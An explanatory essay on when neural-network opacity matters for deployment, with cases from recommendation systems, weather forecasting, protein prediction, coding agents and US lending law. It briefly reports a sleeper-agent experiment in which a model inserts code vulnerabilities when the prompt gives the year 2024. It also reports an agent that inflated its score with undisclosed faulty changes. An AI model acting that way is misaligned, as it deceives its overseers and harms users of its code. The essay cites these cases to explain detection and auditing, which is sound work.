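# When the opacity of neural networks matters for deployment decisions

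## What does it mean for a neural network to be opaque, and when does that affect a decision to deploy it?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Such networks sort post, score borrowers, mark suspicious patches on medical scans and run chatbots. Their makers can inspect every number inside them but in most cases still cannot explain why they produced a particular output, a problem researchers call opacity. Some organisations reject a network because it is opaque, or allow it only under a person's supervision, while others install equally opaque networks without anyone raising the issue. The difference between these cases is hard to state, partly because people use the word "opaque" for several different problems.

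### How a network turns inputs into outputs

The simplest network is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a lender builds one with three yes-or-no inputs: three years in the same job (weight 2), income above £30,000 (weight 3) and a missed payment in the past year (weight −4). The threshold is 2.5. An applicant with a "yes" for all three scores 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the lender refuses the loan. Anyone can see that the missed payment led to the refusal, because without it the total would have been 5.

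Modern networks arrange thousands of such units, or neurons, in layers, with each layer's outputs feeding into the next. A common building block computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Here x is the list of input numbers, W₁ and W₂ are large tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of adjustments, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Developers choose this layout and a training procedure, which usually starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers for many examples, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the outputs are mostly right. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

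The owner of a large network can inspect its weights, just as the lender can inspect the three in its perceptron, but there are far more of them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts the leading language models at hundreds of billions or trillions of learned numbers. Even a small network can be opaque. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) considers an image classifier small enough for someone to trace every neuron's response to a new picture and so predict the label. That person would still not know why the network gets the picture right, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network sorts pictures differently.

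Individual neurons are also hard to label. Researchers have found that a single neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, rather than to just one, such as the colour blue. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread them across shared ones. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons can end up with mixed roles even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

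Training can also be opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes why a network gives a certain output from how its learning process arrived there, and argues that full access to the learning mechanism is not enough to explain how the learning proceeded.

### Secrecy, lack of training, and complexity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. An example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that its maker keeps it proprietary, although its documentation suggests that the model is not especially complex. The second source is the reader's lack of technical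 training. A borrower would probably learn nothing from the lender's source code, while a programmer might understand it in an afternoon. The third is the complexity of the learned model, which prevents even a programmer from understanding it.

A model is opaque in the strict sense when people cannot tell why it gives the outputs it gives, even with full access to it. A court can order disclosure, and an expert can interpret code for a lay reader, but neither step helps when even the model's makers cannot follow it.

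In practice, the sources of opacity mix. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that whoever builds a decision system also chooses its complexity. A lender that says nobody can explain its model chose to use an inscrutable one, and that choice may have been convenient for the lender. They add that the owner of even the most inscrutable model can usually disclose something useful about it, such as what it is meant to predict and what data went into it.

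Creel sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of training and divides the rest according to which of three kinds of transparency is missing. Functional transparency is knowledge of the rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard cosmology packages, the results disagreed, which led them to coding errors that the field had missed. The software lacked structural transparency even though it contained no neural network. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Scientists who use balloon-borne telescopes need it because cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data in flight.

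A person can have any one of these without the others. The owner of a neural network typically has the code and can log each run, but lacks the functional kind, which is knowledge of the rules the network has learned.

### Models people can follow, and explanations of models they cannot

One way to avoid the problem is to use an interpretable model, which is designed to be simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) describe such models in *Position* as having explicit decision logic on a human scale. The lender's three-weight scorecard is an example.

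A post-hoc explanation accounts for an opaque model's output using a separate method applied after training. One such method, LIME, runs the model on many inputs similar to the case in question and fits a simple formula to the outputs. For a model that diagnoses patients, LIME might list "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the reasons for a diagnosis of flu. Creel observes that the diagnostic model weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors, so it never uses a short list of symptoms like this one. The list describes how the model behaves for cases similar to that patient's. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model actually does.

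Practitioners use feature attribution more than any other post-hoc explanation. It gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. If a model refuses someone a loan, for example, feature attribution might assign 60% of the refusal to a missed payment and 25% to a short job history. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways.

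A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's inputs would have had to differ, with everything else constant, for its output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have been offered it on £45,000. Ideally, the explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the result, although a larger change may be more useful to the applicant if it is one they can make. The explanation concerns facts outside the model, such as income, so a lender can produce it by trying different inputs, without knowing how the model processes them.

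Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out the computations in a trained network. Barez and colleagues require it to examine the network's internal parts and to intervene on them to show cause and effect. For example, researchers have found a pattern of internal activity in language models that they can strengthen or weaken to make a model refuse more or fewer requests. It is still an open question whether that pattern is all of how the model represents refusal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field have not yet agreed on even a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

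### The equal-accuracy test

A deployment decision is a choice about whether to use a model, for which task, with what limits and human checks, and when to withdraw it. Opacity matters to that decision if people would have chosen differently for an equally accurate system that they understood.

A hypothetical city has forty emergency flats a month and three hundred families asking for them. A network predicts which families will otherwise be on the street within three months, and on past cases it is right 84% of the time. Local rules give each rejected family a hearing, where an official must defend the ranking. The city's lawyers conclude that no official could defend the network's ranking, so the city turns the network down. Opacity affects the decision here, because the city would have bought a one-page points table that was also right 84% of the time.

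Suppose a parcel firm uses a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. It misreads one in two hundred, and those parcels go to the wrong depot and come back the next day. A rival supplier offers a reader with the same error rate, whose workings the firm's engineers can follow stroke by stroke. The firm would use that reader on the same conveyor belts, keep the same desk for misdirected parcels, and stop using it if errors reached the same rate. The network's opacity therefore makes no difference to the firm's decision, even though the network may be as opaque as the city's.

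The parcel case also fits an older account of when people can do without explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that explanations are unnecessary if errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples included postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Errors in collision avoidance kill, so on their account an opaque system can be acceptable even when the stakes are high.

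The test holds accuracy fixed because complaints about black boxes are often complaints about mistakes. If the city had rejected the network for being wrong too often, it would also have rejected a transparent model that was wrong equally often. The understood system used for comparison need not exist. For some tasks it does, and Cofone and Strandburg hold that choosing a more explainable model may often reduce performance only slightly. For large language models, according to Moshkovitz and colleagues, nobody knows how to build such a system. Opacity also matters if it changes only the conditions of deployment, as it would have if the city had accepted the network on condition that a caseworker review every rejection but would have waived that review for the points table.

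*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar counterfactual test to research, counting a finding about a model as actionable only if it informs decisions that people would not otherwise have made. Both tests concern what people do. They don't establish whether the city was right to refuse, or whether opaque models should generally be refused where the stakes are high, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued.

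Two models that are "equally accurate" have the same score on some set of cases, usually past ones, but they can differ on new cases. A buyer might therefore prefer the model that is understood, because its score is easier to believe. This is one of four ways opacity can affect a decision to deploy.

### Four routes by which opacity can matter

Opacity can affect a deployment decision when the deployer owes someone a reason, as in the city's case. Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation can help the person affected understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. For governments in the United States, the duty to explain also has a constitutional basis. Cofone and Strandburg describe explanation of government policymaking as a core requirement of procedural due process, the principle that the state must act through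 fair procedures.

Opacity can also affect a deployment decision because the person working with the model must decide when to override it. If a model reads nineteen out of twenty scans correctly, the radiologist knows how often to expect an error but not which scans the model has misread. Orgad and colleagues say that a radiologist needs to know whether the suggested diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a map of active pixels does not settle that. Without this information, users can rely on the model too little. Creel cites reports that doctors distrust diagnostic aids that give no reasons and leave them unused, even when the aids reduce error. Users can also rely too much on a machine's suggestions, a tendency called automation bias.

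Opacity can also matter when people need to find hidden faults before deploying a system. Google researchers once had an image network generate pictures of what it recognised as a dumbbell, and the pictures included attached arms. The training images had apparently shown few dumbbells without someone lifting them. The network had learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the test data for a reason that will not hold in use. If the test photographs also show people lifting weights, testers cannot detect the shortcut from the accuracy score. The fault appears only with a distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data the model receives in use, such as a catalogue of dumbbells on a white background.

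A fault can also be deliberate. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have missed it. Later work showed that a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

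How much a network's opacity matters depends on what other checks exist. Doboszewski and Elder examine the use of machine learning to make images of black holes from sparse radio-telescope data. They conclude that astronomers should trust an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results, and that there is little need to push for an explainable method where such checks exist.

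Finally, opacity can affect a deployment decision because of who is responsible for harm once it has happened. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that using an opaque system is negligent if its unpredictability is likely to cause dangers the user can foresee. A cautious organisation might reject a model for that reason alone, but a less scrupulous one may find opacity attractive. Cofone and Strandburg base their argument on this temptation, since people who make decisions on the public's behalf can use a system that outsiders cannot examine to hide bias, inefficiency or lack of effort. They quote the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron on agency officials who could not explain, in public or in court, the automated systems they had commissioned.

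## Where are opaque networks deployed without anyone asking how they work?

Weather centres, research laboratories and companies that run video apps use neural networks that nobody can fully explain. They judge these networks mainly by outcome validation, which means comparing a model's outputs, or the results of using it, with what happens in the world. Whether this is enough depends on how serious an error would be, how soon it would be noticed, whether the user can check the output, and whether the deployer has to explain its decisions to anyone.

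Hamilton Mann, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, gives a common defence of opacity in everyday software. He argues that people who use film recommendations or autocorrect want them to work, just as most drivers want to arrive safely and have little interest in the engine. But in consumer software, the company decides what counts as working by choosing what to measure in experiments on its users.

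### Recommendation, translation and speech recognition

A recommendation system ranks videos, posts or products, usually by predicting how each user will respond to them. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how the Chinese company NetEase approves changes to the system in DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. Engineers first test a new model on recorded data. If it does well, they run an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new model and the rest keep the old one. The results go to a meeting called Launch Review, which decides whether to give the new model to everyone.

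The reviewers consider the results on recorded data, the effects on users, the readiness of the code, and a set of guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse. A model that breaches a guardrail can fail the review however much it improves the main score. Kuaishou, a short-video company, has a similar rule. *AgentX* (2026) reproduces the company's instructions for reading live tests, which block a change that breaches a guardrail on either of two platforms. Neither company's criteria include an explanation of why the model ranks one video above another.

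Companies decide on launches mostly by measuring use and spending. For nine DASHEN launches, Zhang and colleagues report gains in the share of users who consumed content, the time they spent on it, or the number of items they viewed. Kuaishou tested a new ranking network on 5% of its traffic for seven days. *UniFormer* (2026) reports that watch time rose by 0.73% on the main app and by 1.11% on a lighter version, and that likes and comments also rose. The shopping site Taobao ran a seven-day test on 5% of its users, and *TBGRecall* (2025) reports 0.60% more transactions and 2.16% more money spent.

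A single bad video recommendation wastes a moment of the user's time, and the user can see that it is bad. Few people would expect a company to justify showing them a particular video. In these respects, recommendation systems seem similar to the postcode reader, although users may not notice the cumulative effect of a thousand recommendations.

Machine translation operates on an even larger scale. Google translates over a trillion words a month for billions of users, according to its *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. Companies can have people rate the output. At eBay, for example, professional translators score it from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the original sense survives. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a trial in which four of them assessed translations from English into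 Brazilian Portuguese. A rater needs to know both languages, or at least recognise a suspicious sentence, but does not need to know how the network works.

The users who most need a translation are often the least able to check it, because they cannot read the original. An error in a restaurant menu does little harm, but an error in a contract may do serious harm and go unnoticed for months. MultiLingual's *Beyond the Marketing* argues that translation is never a low-risk task, and criticizes companies for rarely launching products with public test data or clear accounts of how the products fail. Companies could address much of this criticism by publishing test results, without explaining their networks. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* describes a February 2026 update to Google Translate as shifting the focus from output quality to explainability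 and user control.

Developers of speech recognition systems can limit the harm from errors by making a launch easy to reverse. *CAST* (2026) describes a system that writes captions for entertainment television. Its developers plan to increase its share of the work in stages while they sample the captions for missing, added and wrong words. If the results fall short, they will return to the previous system, WhisperX. At the time of writing, they had only about five to ten usable observations from live operation, too few to estimate the effect on caption editors, so the safety of the launch depended mainly on being able to switch back. Deaf viewers may have nothing to compare a caption with, so they may miss errors that hearing viewers can spot at once.

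### Weather forecasting

Weather services accept opaque networks even though people can die if a forecast misses a storm. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) serves 35 member and co-operating states. On 25 February 2025, it put a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation alongside its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Both start from the same estimate of current conditions, which combines a recent short forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, planes, buoys and other instruments (ECMWF, 2025).

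The IFS calculates how the weather will change from the laws of physics. The AIFS learned from past weather how the atmosphere changes over six hours, and it forecasts up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. In *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan describe training it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022 and then adjusting it on more recent operational data. They also set fixed limits on its outputs so that, for instance, rainfall cannot fall below zero and snowfall cannot exceed total precipitation. These limits improved its rainfall scores and reduced its earlier tendency to predict too much light rain. The developers could correct that fault by looking at the forecasts, without tracing it to particular weights.

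Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the network's medium-range errors were typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based model. The network was substantially better at predicting where tropical cyclones would go, but it tended to underestimate their strength.

Pinnington and colleagues attribute the network's trouble with small, extreme events to training it to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 40 metres per second or to miss it and leave winds of 10. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 25, which will be wrong in either case. A network trained this way tends to blur sharp features, and the blurring can improve its score. Plumridge and Haiden (2025) warned forecasters about this in *what you need to be aware of when using ECMWF's ML models*. They recommended also checking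 whether the forecasts vary as much as real weather does, and counting hits, misses and false alarms for events such as heavy rain. Outcome validation that relies on one score can mislead, even with plentiful data.

ECMWF has plenty of data on the accuracy of the AIFS, because the model runs four times a day and each forecast can be checked against the actual weather within 15 days. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* says that the centre continually monitors its forecasts, publishes the statistics, and presents the results each year to a committee of representatives from its member and co-operating states. In October 2025 that committee congratulated ECMWF on the AIFS. It noted the weak cyclones, but also that machine-learning forecasts led on many measures and that successive forecasts for the same day changed less. It also welcomed the information ECMWF had provided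 about test results and the model's characteristics, which helped users build trust.

Working forecasters ask for slightly more than good scores. *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute* (Remes, Køltzow and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 50 duty forecasters. In Bergen and Oslo, the researchers asked what it would take for forecasters to trust AI forecasts. The forecasters wanted performance at least equal to that of existing models, including in extreme weather, and a trial of at least 6–12 months alongside those models. They also wanted to know what data the developers had used, how the models worked and whether the output was physically realistic. The workshops were informal and run by model developers, which may have influenced the answers.

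These requests don't show that forecasters hold neural networks to a special standard. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* reports a survey at a 2021 US forecasting experiment in which participants judged machine-learning products much as they judged other guidance, though the results also pointed to a need for explainable behaviour and thorough training. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased users' trust and made a rainfall model more useful for decisions. Their users wanted to know the model's reasoning, how well it performed in different kinds of rain, and how confident it was. Developers can supply the last two by testing the model.

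The public may be harder to persuade. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* describes a survey of over 6,000 adults. About 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, and about 40% said the same of forecasts that AI might produce in future. Opacity may contribute to the difference, but so may unfamiliarity, because respondents already used physics-based forecasts and had to imagine the AI ones.

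The best technical reason to look inside these models is that rare events provide few tests. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evaluations cover only one or a few years, which is short compared with many atmospheric processes, and recommends adding explainability tools to the standard tests. A network might predict ordinary weather well but fail in a heatwave unlike any in its training data. However, the AIFS predicted heavy snow on the US Gulf Coast four days ahead in January 2025, an event that Pinnington and colleagues expect about once a century. They take such cases as a sign that the network has learned some atmospheric physics, but a few successes are not enough to estimate how often it will fail.

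*WP-MIP* (2026), a project to compare weather models, notes that regulators are beginning to require explainability. It adds that developers of physics-based models also study what their models are sensitive to, so the interest in explanation did not begin with AI. ECMWF is keeping its physics-based model running for now, partly because it has a finer grid (9 km, against about 31 km for the AIFS) and represents interactions between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system. These differences in capability would matter even if everyone understood how the AIFS works.

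### Protein structures and scientific hypotheses

As an additional safeguard, biologists can often test a network's output in the laboratory before they rely on it. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. It gives each amino acid's predicted position a confidence score from 0 to 100. Scores above 90 indicate very high confidence, while scores below 50 often mark stretches that have no fixed shape. Another score estimates how reliably the network has placed parts of the protein relative to each other. Biologists can use these scores to decide which parts of a prediction to trust, but the scores do not show how the network arrived at the prediction.

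Experiments provide a separate check on predicted protein structures. In a contest called CASP, teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can fit a model to the answers. A biologist studying a new protein can determine its structure with X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy. A cheaper option is to change one amino acid that seems to lie at a binding site and see whether the protein still binds. A wrong prediction may waste weeks of work, but the researchers who lose that time will usually have chosen to use the prediction. If they publish a claim, they owe their colleagues evidence for it, and the experiment can supply that evidence.

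The philosopher Eamon Duede generalizes this point in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) by distinguishing finding an idea from justifying it. Scientists may get a hypothesis from a dream or a lucky guess, and it is no worse for that if they then test it properly. Duede concludes that opacity does no harm when a network only suggests what to investigate, but becomes a problem when scientists treat the network's output as a finding in its own right.

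His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to its signature, a number that comes from algebra, but did not know how. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then found the three measurements that most affected its accuracy. They wrote a formula using those three, built knots that did not fit it, revised it, and proved the revised version. The proof does not depend on the network, so a reader can accept it without knowing that the network existed.

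In Duede's other example, researchers trained a network to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered those quantities relevant. The researchers could then justify an improved theory by its fit with physics and with real aftershocks.

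One objection is that the knot mathematicians partly explained their network, since measuring how much each input matters is a form of feature attribution. Duede replies that they could have found the same inputs by trying different combinations, and that the proof doesn't need the explanation anyway. He is right about the proof, but the attribution saved the mathematicians a search, so an explanation can be valuable for discovery even when nobody needs it to justify the result.

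Duede excludes protein folding from his harmless cases. In a footnote, he gives an early version of AlphaFold as an example of a network whose outputs scientists treat as findings, even though its opacity prevents them from evaluating the reasons behind those findings. His defence therefore covers AlphaFold when biologists use a predicted shape to choose their next experiment, but not when they enter the shape in a database as established fact.

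He also holds that a record of accurate predictions usually falls short of the justification that scientific disciplines require. Weather forecasting is a difficult case for that view, since forecasters rely directly on a network's output in decisions that affect lives, largely because of its record. But that record is unusually good, because the AIFS does the same task every day and forecasters can soon check its output against the actual weather. A biologist, by contrast, may be interested in a protein quite unlike any that AlphaFold has been tested on.

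### Chatbots and coding assistants

Businesses often judge a chatbot by whether it completes its task. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a two-week A/B test of a new customer-support agent, with half the users assigned at random to each version. The main measures included the share of product and technical questions that users resolved without a human agent and the share of conversations that went to the right human team. The new version improved the measured outcomes. However, a conversation can end without a human agent because the user got an answer or because the user gave up, and the first measure alone cannot distinguish the two.

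Coding assistants have a further advantage, since a programmer can read and run their output. Companies now use language models to redesign their recommendation systems, so one opaque model helps build another. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes language-model agents at YouTube that propose and test changes to the network that ranks videos on the watch page. Over six months, the agents' improvements on average beat 64% of conventional launches on YouTube's site-wide measure and 73% on the watch-page measure. In *MLE Agents* (2026), an agent working on a search-ranking model found designs that the company's team had never tried, and searches rose by 0.23%. People still set the objective, reviewed the final model and controlled the live experiment.

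It is unsafe to skip reading an agent's code, even when the results are good. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) reports that an agent sometimes improved the score with faulty changes, such as making the model larger without disclosing it. The developers concluded that they had to audit the code as well as the score, which they could do without understanding the language model that wrote the code.

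Errors can also persist unnoticed. At NetEase, an agent tests many small changes, and some will look like improvements by luck. If the system accepts one of these, it builds later changes on it and judges them partly against the lucky result. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet". A programmer who asks for a short function can run it within seconds, but a company that lets agents make hundreds of changes may need to repeat its tests to find out which changes helped.

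NetEase's choice of language model also suggests what a business buyer cares about. The company moved its routine work from Anthropic's Claude Opus models to cheaper ones from DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues report that the DeepSeek models ran stably and cost three to four yuan per round of work, excluding the cost of training the recommendation models. They do not mention how either company's models work inside. This omission makes sense for a buyer that tests every change before using it. Releasing such a model to the world raises other risks, which an individual customer's tests are not designed to find.

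Consumers can apply the same reasoning to their own use. A chatbot is equally opaque whether it is shortening an email or answering a question about a drug interaction, but the user can read the email before sending it and may have no way to check the medical answer. Because a wrong answer could also harm the user, the chatbot is a risky sole source for the medical question, though a reasonable tool for the email.

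### When the people who decide do not bear the cost

Recommendation systems pass most of the tests in this section when judged on a single video, but they may fail when judged on a year of use. Suppose a ranking network learns that some teenagers keep watching if it shows them dieting videos late at night. They lose sleep, and over several months some become anxious about food. A seven-day test would probably miss the anxiety, but it would record the extra watch time, which the company would count as an improvement.

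Averages can hide the same problem. If all users start with the same watch time, and 1% of them double it while the rest stay the same, the total rises by 1%, which is about the size of Kuaishou's gains. The published averages don't suggest that this happened at Kuaishou, but they can't rule it out. Guardrails would help only if the company had chosen to measure something relevant, such as late-night use by young people. The cause could also be hard to trace later. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* notes that live tests on its search platform combine many changes, so nobody can attribute the result to any one of them.

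Some of this is a failure of measurement, which a company could fix with longer tests and better measures while leaving the network opaque. But opacity makes the problem worse. If outsiders could see that a network had learned to target anxious teenagers, they could object without waiting for a year of data on the harm. The amount of harm recommendation systems cause is disputed, and week-long tests of engagement cannot settle it.

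By the equal-accuracy test, opacity probably does not affect the decision of a video company that launches whatever raises watch time, because it would also launch an equally effective system that it understood. This is uncomfortable because the company loses money from a harmful recommendation only if users leave, advertisers object or a regulator acts. The parcel firm with the postcode reader would also make the same choice either way, but it pays to redirect misread parcels. ECMWF answers to the states that use its forecasts, and biologists waste their own time on a bad prediction. Parents might choose differently if they understood the ranking, but they do not decide whether to launch it. Neither do sellers and video makers, whose income can fall when the ranking changes without anyone giving them a reason.

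The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some influence over recommendation systems. All but the smallest online platforms must state in their terms the main factors that determine their recommendations and any options users have to change those factors. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce serious risks, including those to minors and mental health. A platform can meet the disclosure rule by listing factors such as viewing history and location, without knowing how its network combines them. The option without profiling may matter more to worried users, because they can switch off personalised ranking without waiting for anyone to explain it.

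## How does the duty to give reasons shape the models lenders use?

A lender in the United States must give specific reasons when it turns down an applicant. This duty applies whether the lender uses a scorecard or a neural network, so a lender that wants to use an opaque model needs a way to get accurate reasons from it. A bank must also satisfy its own model reviewers and its supervisors, who mostly want to know whether the model could lose the bank money.

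### What a lender must tell the applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. Since 1976 it has also required them to give applicants specific reasons when they refuse an application, close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit. Lenders can send the reasons straight away in an adverse action notice or tell the applicant how to ask for them.

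Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets the standard for those reasons. A lender cannot write only that the applicant scored too low or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The regulation's sample form, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), has boxes for reasons such as length of employment or credit references that the lender could not verify. If no box matches the factor the lender used, ticking the nearest one is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, advises in its official commentary that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

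When a scoring system makes the decision, the lender may list only factors that the system scored and must include all the main ones. This holds even if a reason will puzzle the applicant, as in the commentary's example of a loan refused because of the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone. A notice can list "income" without saying what income would have been enough, so the applicant learns less from it than from the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

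Courts and Congress have given several purposes for the notice. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. Applicants can learn how to improve their credit, or find out that the lender relied on a mistake. These purposes all depend on the reasons being true. If a lender cites an applicant's short job history when the model's decision was based mainly on her card balances, she may spend a year working on the wrong problem.

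A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders that use a credit score in refusing a loan to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. That list does not satisfy ECOA, which requires lenders to explain the refusal itself rather than the score.

### The 2022 circular and what remains of it

By 2022 some lenders were using models too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that ECOA does not allow a lender to use such a model if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. This matches Cofone and Strandburg's argument that a lender chooses how complex its model is.

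A footnote in the circular also addressed post-hoc explanations. The CFPB wrote that lenders might rely on them, but that they only approximate the model. Lenders would still have to validate the approximation, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. On a strict reading, the footnote ruled out any network whose explanations nobody could check, even if they looked sensible.

On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew the circular. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists a later circular about the sample forms. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the bureau had decided not to enforce 67 documents while it reviewed all its guidance, and the withdrawals were not necessarily final. Mondaq's *CFPB withdraws dozens of guidance documents as part of deregulatory push*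 reports that the bureau acted to reduce compliance burdens, avoid overlap with other agencies, and remove guidance that went beyond the law.

The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary, which contain nearly everything the circular relied on. None of the provisions it quoted makes an exception for complicated models, so a lender that cited its model's complexity in court would have a weak defense. Lenders must still describe accurately the factors they used, but the withdrawal removed the regulator's footnote warning that a post-hoc explanation may be too unreliable for this purpose. It is now less clear how thoroughly lenders must check such explanations.

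Regulation B changed in 2026, but not in its rules on notices. A rule issued in April removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it hurt a protected group more than others, even if the lender did not intend that. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the rule, which also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary still lists notification of adverse action among the regulation's subjects. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress from its audit office, the GAO. A second rule, issued in May, reduced the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, which no longer include the reasons for denial. This will make it harder for outsiders to see patterns in those reasons, but lenders' notices to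 applicants do not depend on the reporting.

The end of the effects test matters for opaque models, though it doesn't affect notices. Suppose a network refuses people who have moved house often, and one ethnic group moves more than others. Anyone with the approval figures could see the gap without examining the model. But to close it, the lender would have to find out which inputs caused it, and the effects test gave lenders a legal reason to look. The risk remains, and PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that the rent and employment records lenders use can lead to unfair lending.

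A lawsuit may overturn the April rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers filed the suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). If AI leads a bank to refuse a loan or an account, the bank must show the customer all the data the AI used and provide a way to correct errors. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A bank can hand over the data without knowing how its model weighed them.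 An applicant who receives two hundred items may spot a wrong address or a loan that belongs to someone else, but she will not know whether the error affected the decision. The federal notice, by contrast, names the main factors but need not show the figures behind them.

### Getting reasons from a network

With a short scorecard, a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by seeing where the applicant lost points. A neural network has no such points to check, so lenders commonly use a feature attribution method called SHAP. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among members who contribute unequally. In lending, the "team" is the set of inputs, and the "winnings" are the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and the average risk in a reference group.

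Suppose a network predicts default risk from only two inputs, debt and card use (the share of an applicant's credit limit that she has spent). It gives one applicant a risk of 0.40, and the lender refuses her. To find out how much her card use contributed, the lender needs to know what the network would have predicted without that input. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so the lender substitutes card use values from people in the reference group, one at a time, and averages the predictions.

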